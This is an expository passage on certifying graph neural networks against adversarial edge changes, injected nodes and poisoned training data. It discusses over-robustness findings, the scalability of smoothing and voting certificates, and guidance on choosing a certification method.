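Certified accuracy counts a correct prediction as a success if no allowed change to the graph can alter it, but edges carry information about the correct label. If a paper in a citation graph loses all its links to biology papers and gains five links to physics papers, perhaps its predicted label should change.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) measures how often this happens on artificial graphs with 1,000 nodes in two classes. The probability of an edge is 0.63% between two nodes of the same class and 0.15% between two nodes of different classes, values chosen to match the average node in Cora. Because the rules that generated the graphs are known, the best possible classifier is known too. It picks a node's most likely class given the features, the edges and the other nodes' labels, and the right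 answer for that node changes whenever the classifier's prediction changes.

Each neighbour in class A makes class A 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely relative to class B. Ignoring its features, a node with three neighbours in A and one in B is therefore about 18 times as likely to belong to A as to B. If an attacker connects the node to three more nodes in B, class B becomes 4.2 times as likely as A. The best answer is then B, unless the features strongly favour A, but a certificate for three added edges would guarantee that the prediction stays A.

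Gosch and colleagues connected each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the right answer changed. The columns differ in how much the features alone reveal, measured by the accuracy of the best classifier that ignores edges:

| Edges added to the node | Features alone: 59.0% | 76.5% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
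| 3 | 53.8% | 38.2% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 73.0% | 58.1% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| its number of neighbours plus 2 | 100% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The 76.5% column is the closest to Cora-ML, where a network that uses no edges reaches 74%, although Cora-ML has seven classes. In that column, three added edges change the right answer for 38% of nodes. A certificate for three changes should therefore cover at most 62% of nodes, because certifying more would guarantee wrong answers for some of them.

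Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps a prediction that the best classifier would change. For each test node, they divide the number of changes the model withstands by the node's number of neighbours. They then average the results and calculate what share of that average comes from changes beyond the point where the right answer changes. Every graph neural network they tested was over-robust when edges mattered for the task. In the 59% setting, with as many changes allowed as the node had neighbours, the share was 30.3% for a graph convolutional network.

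That figure comes from a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the share was 11.4%. Combining the network with label propagation lowered the share under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

On real graphs nobody knows the best classifier, so the evidence for over-robustness is indirect. In Cora-ML, the typical paper with one neighbour kept its predicted class after more than ten added edges connected it to papers of one other class. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most robust quarter of predictions. Voting with hundreds of parts goes much further, certifying nearly 200 changes for a paper with six neighbours.

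Whether this is a fault depends on whether the new edges are genuine. If they are, they are evidence about the node, and a model that can't respond to them ignores useful evidence. If an attacker forged them, the old prediction is still the right one, because a fraudster who befriends fifty honest users is still a fraudster. The best classifier in these experiments assumes that every edge arose naturally, so forged edges would lead it to the wrong prediction. A large certified radius is therefore most valuable where links are easy to fake, and could do harm where an account may really change owners.

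Gosch and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict for one newly added node. If robustness means changing the prediction exactly when the right answer changes, the most accurate classifier is also perfectly robust.

### How large the graphs can be

Li and Wang used voting to certify Amazon2M, the largest graph in these experiments, with 2,449,029 products and 61,859,140 edges. With 80 parts, the time per training round rose from 3.2 to 287 seconds. Lai and colleagues later added their repair step on the same graph, which increased the running time by less than 6%.

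Smoothing against added edges becomes harder as a graph grows. Bojchevski and colleagues made the calculation of the certificate independent of the graph's size, but the number of samples still depends on it. In a larger graph with the same average number of neighbours $\bar d$, the noise must add each missing edge with a smaller probability, or the random edges will outnumber the real ones. If the two are to be equal in number, $p_+$ has to be about $\bar d/n$ for $n$ nodes. By the earlier formula, certifying a single added edge then takes about

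$$2\,(1-p_-)\,\ln(1/\alpha)\,\frac{n}{\bar d}$$

unanimous samples. At $p_-=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.01$, that is about 2,700 for Cora-ML and 268,000 for Amazon2M. An ordinary network takes 1.1 seconds to classify Amazon2M's test nodes, so the samples would take more than three days, even if creating the noisy graphs took no time.

Poisoning certificates reach their limits sooner. ST-GPA covers changed edges on PubMed but not effectively on OGB-arxiv. There, finding the predicted edges takes 43% of the time for each part and training on the resulting denser graph takes another 51%, so finding edges faster would save less than half the time. The memory needed by PGNNCert's code limited Gosch and colleagues to 60 parts.

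For exact search, the size of the whole graph matters less than the number of changeable edges near the target. If the attacker can only delete edges, a node's prediction depends only on its own neighbourhood. The citation graphs in these tests had at most 3,312 nodes. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* also reports results for 1,000 randomly chosen nodes in each of two larger fraud-detection graphs.

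### Choosing a certificate

Exact search is the natural choice for a deployed model that nobody can retrain, provided that the model's weights are available and the list of changeable edges is short. The verifier GNNev accepts trained GraphSAGE models from a common software library and can also include features that an attacker controls. In one test on Amazon reviews, changing only username length, within a range of 1 to 10, flipped 29.1% of predictions. For a PageRank-based model with local budgets, policy iteration is also exact and is faster. Smoothing needs only the model's outputs, but the owner must deploy the majority vote in place of the original model.

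On a small safety-critical graph, it may be enough to try every possible change. A molecule with 20 atoms has 190 pairs of atoms, so there are 1,143,325 ways to change between one and three of them. Checking them all takes 19 minutes at a thousand graphs per second, and this works for any architecture. Allowing more than three changes requires exact search, restricted to changes that an expert considers physically possible. If that search takes too long, smoothing is an alternative, and it is more practical on a small graph than on a large sparse one.

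An open network, where anyone can create accounts, needs a guarantee against injected nodes. If the platform limits how many links a new account can make, node-aware bi-smoothing can use that limit, and its collective version gives better results when many accounts matter at once. Without such a limit, node-based voting is better. In Li and Wang's comparison, voting also certified far more nodes than bi-smoothing when each injected node had only five edges. But on a sparse network, an edge-free model may be just as accurate and is immune to injected nodes, so it should be tried first. Voting is more useful where accounts have dozens of links.

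Most of these methods are unsuitable when the training data are untrusted, because a certificate against evasion can be valid for a poisoned model and so guarantee that the model keeps giving the attacker's answer. For poisoned edges, ST-GPA is the strongest option on graphs of moderate size where linked nodes usually share a class. For poisoned labels, it also works on larger graphs. Sabanayagam and colleagues' exact method also covers poisoned labels, but it can handle at most 100 to 200 labels. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 5% of the labels changed, the exact method certified 68.7% accuracy and ST-GPA certified 66.5%, a difference well within the variation between runs.
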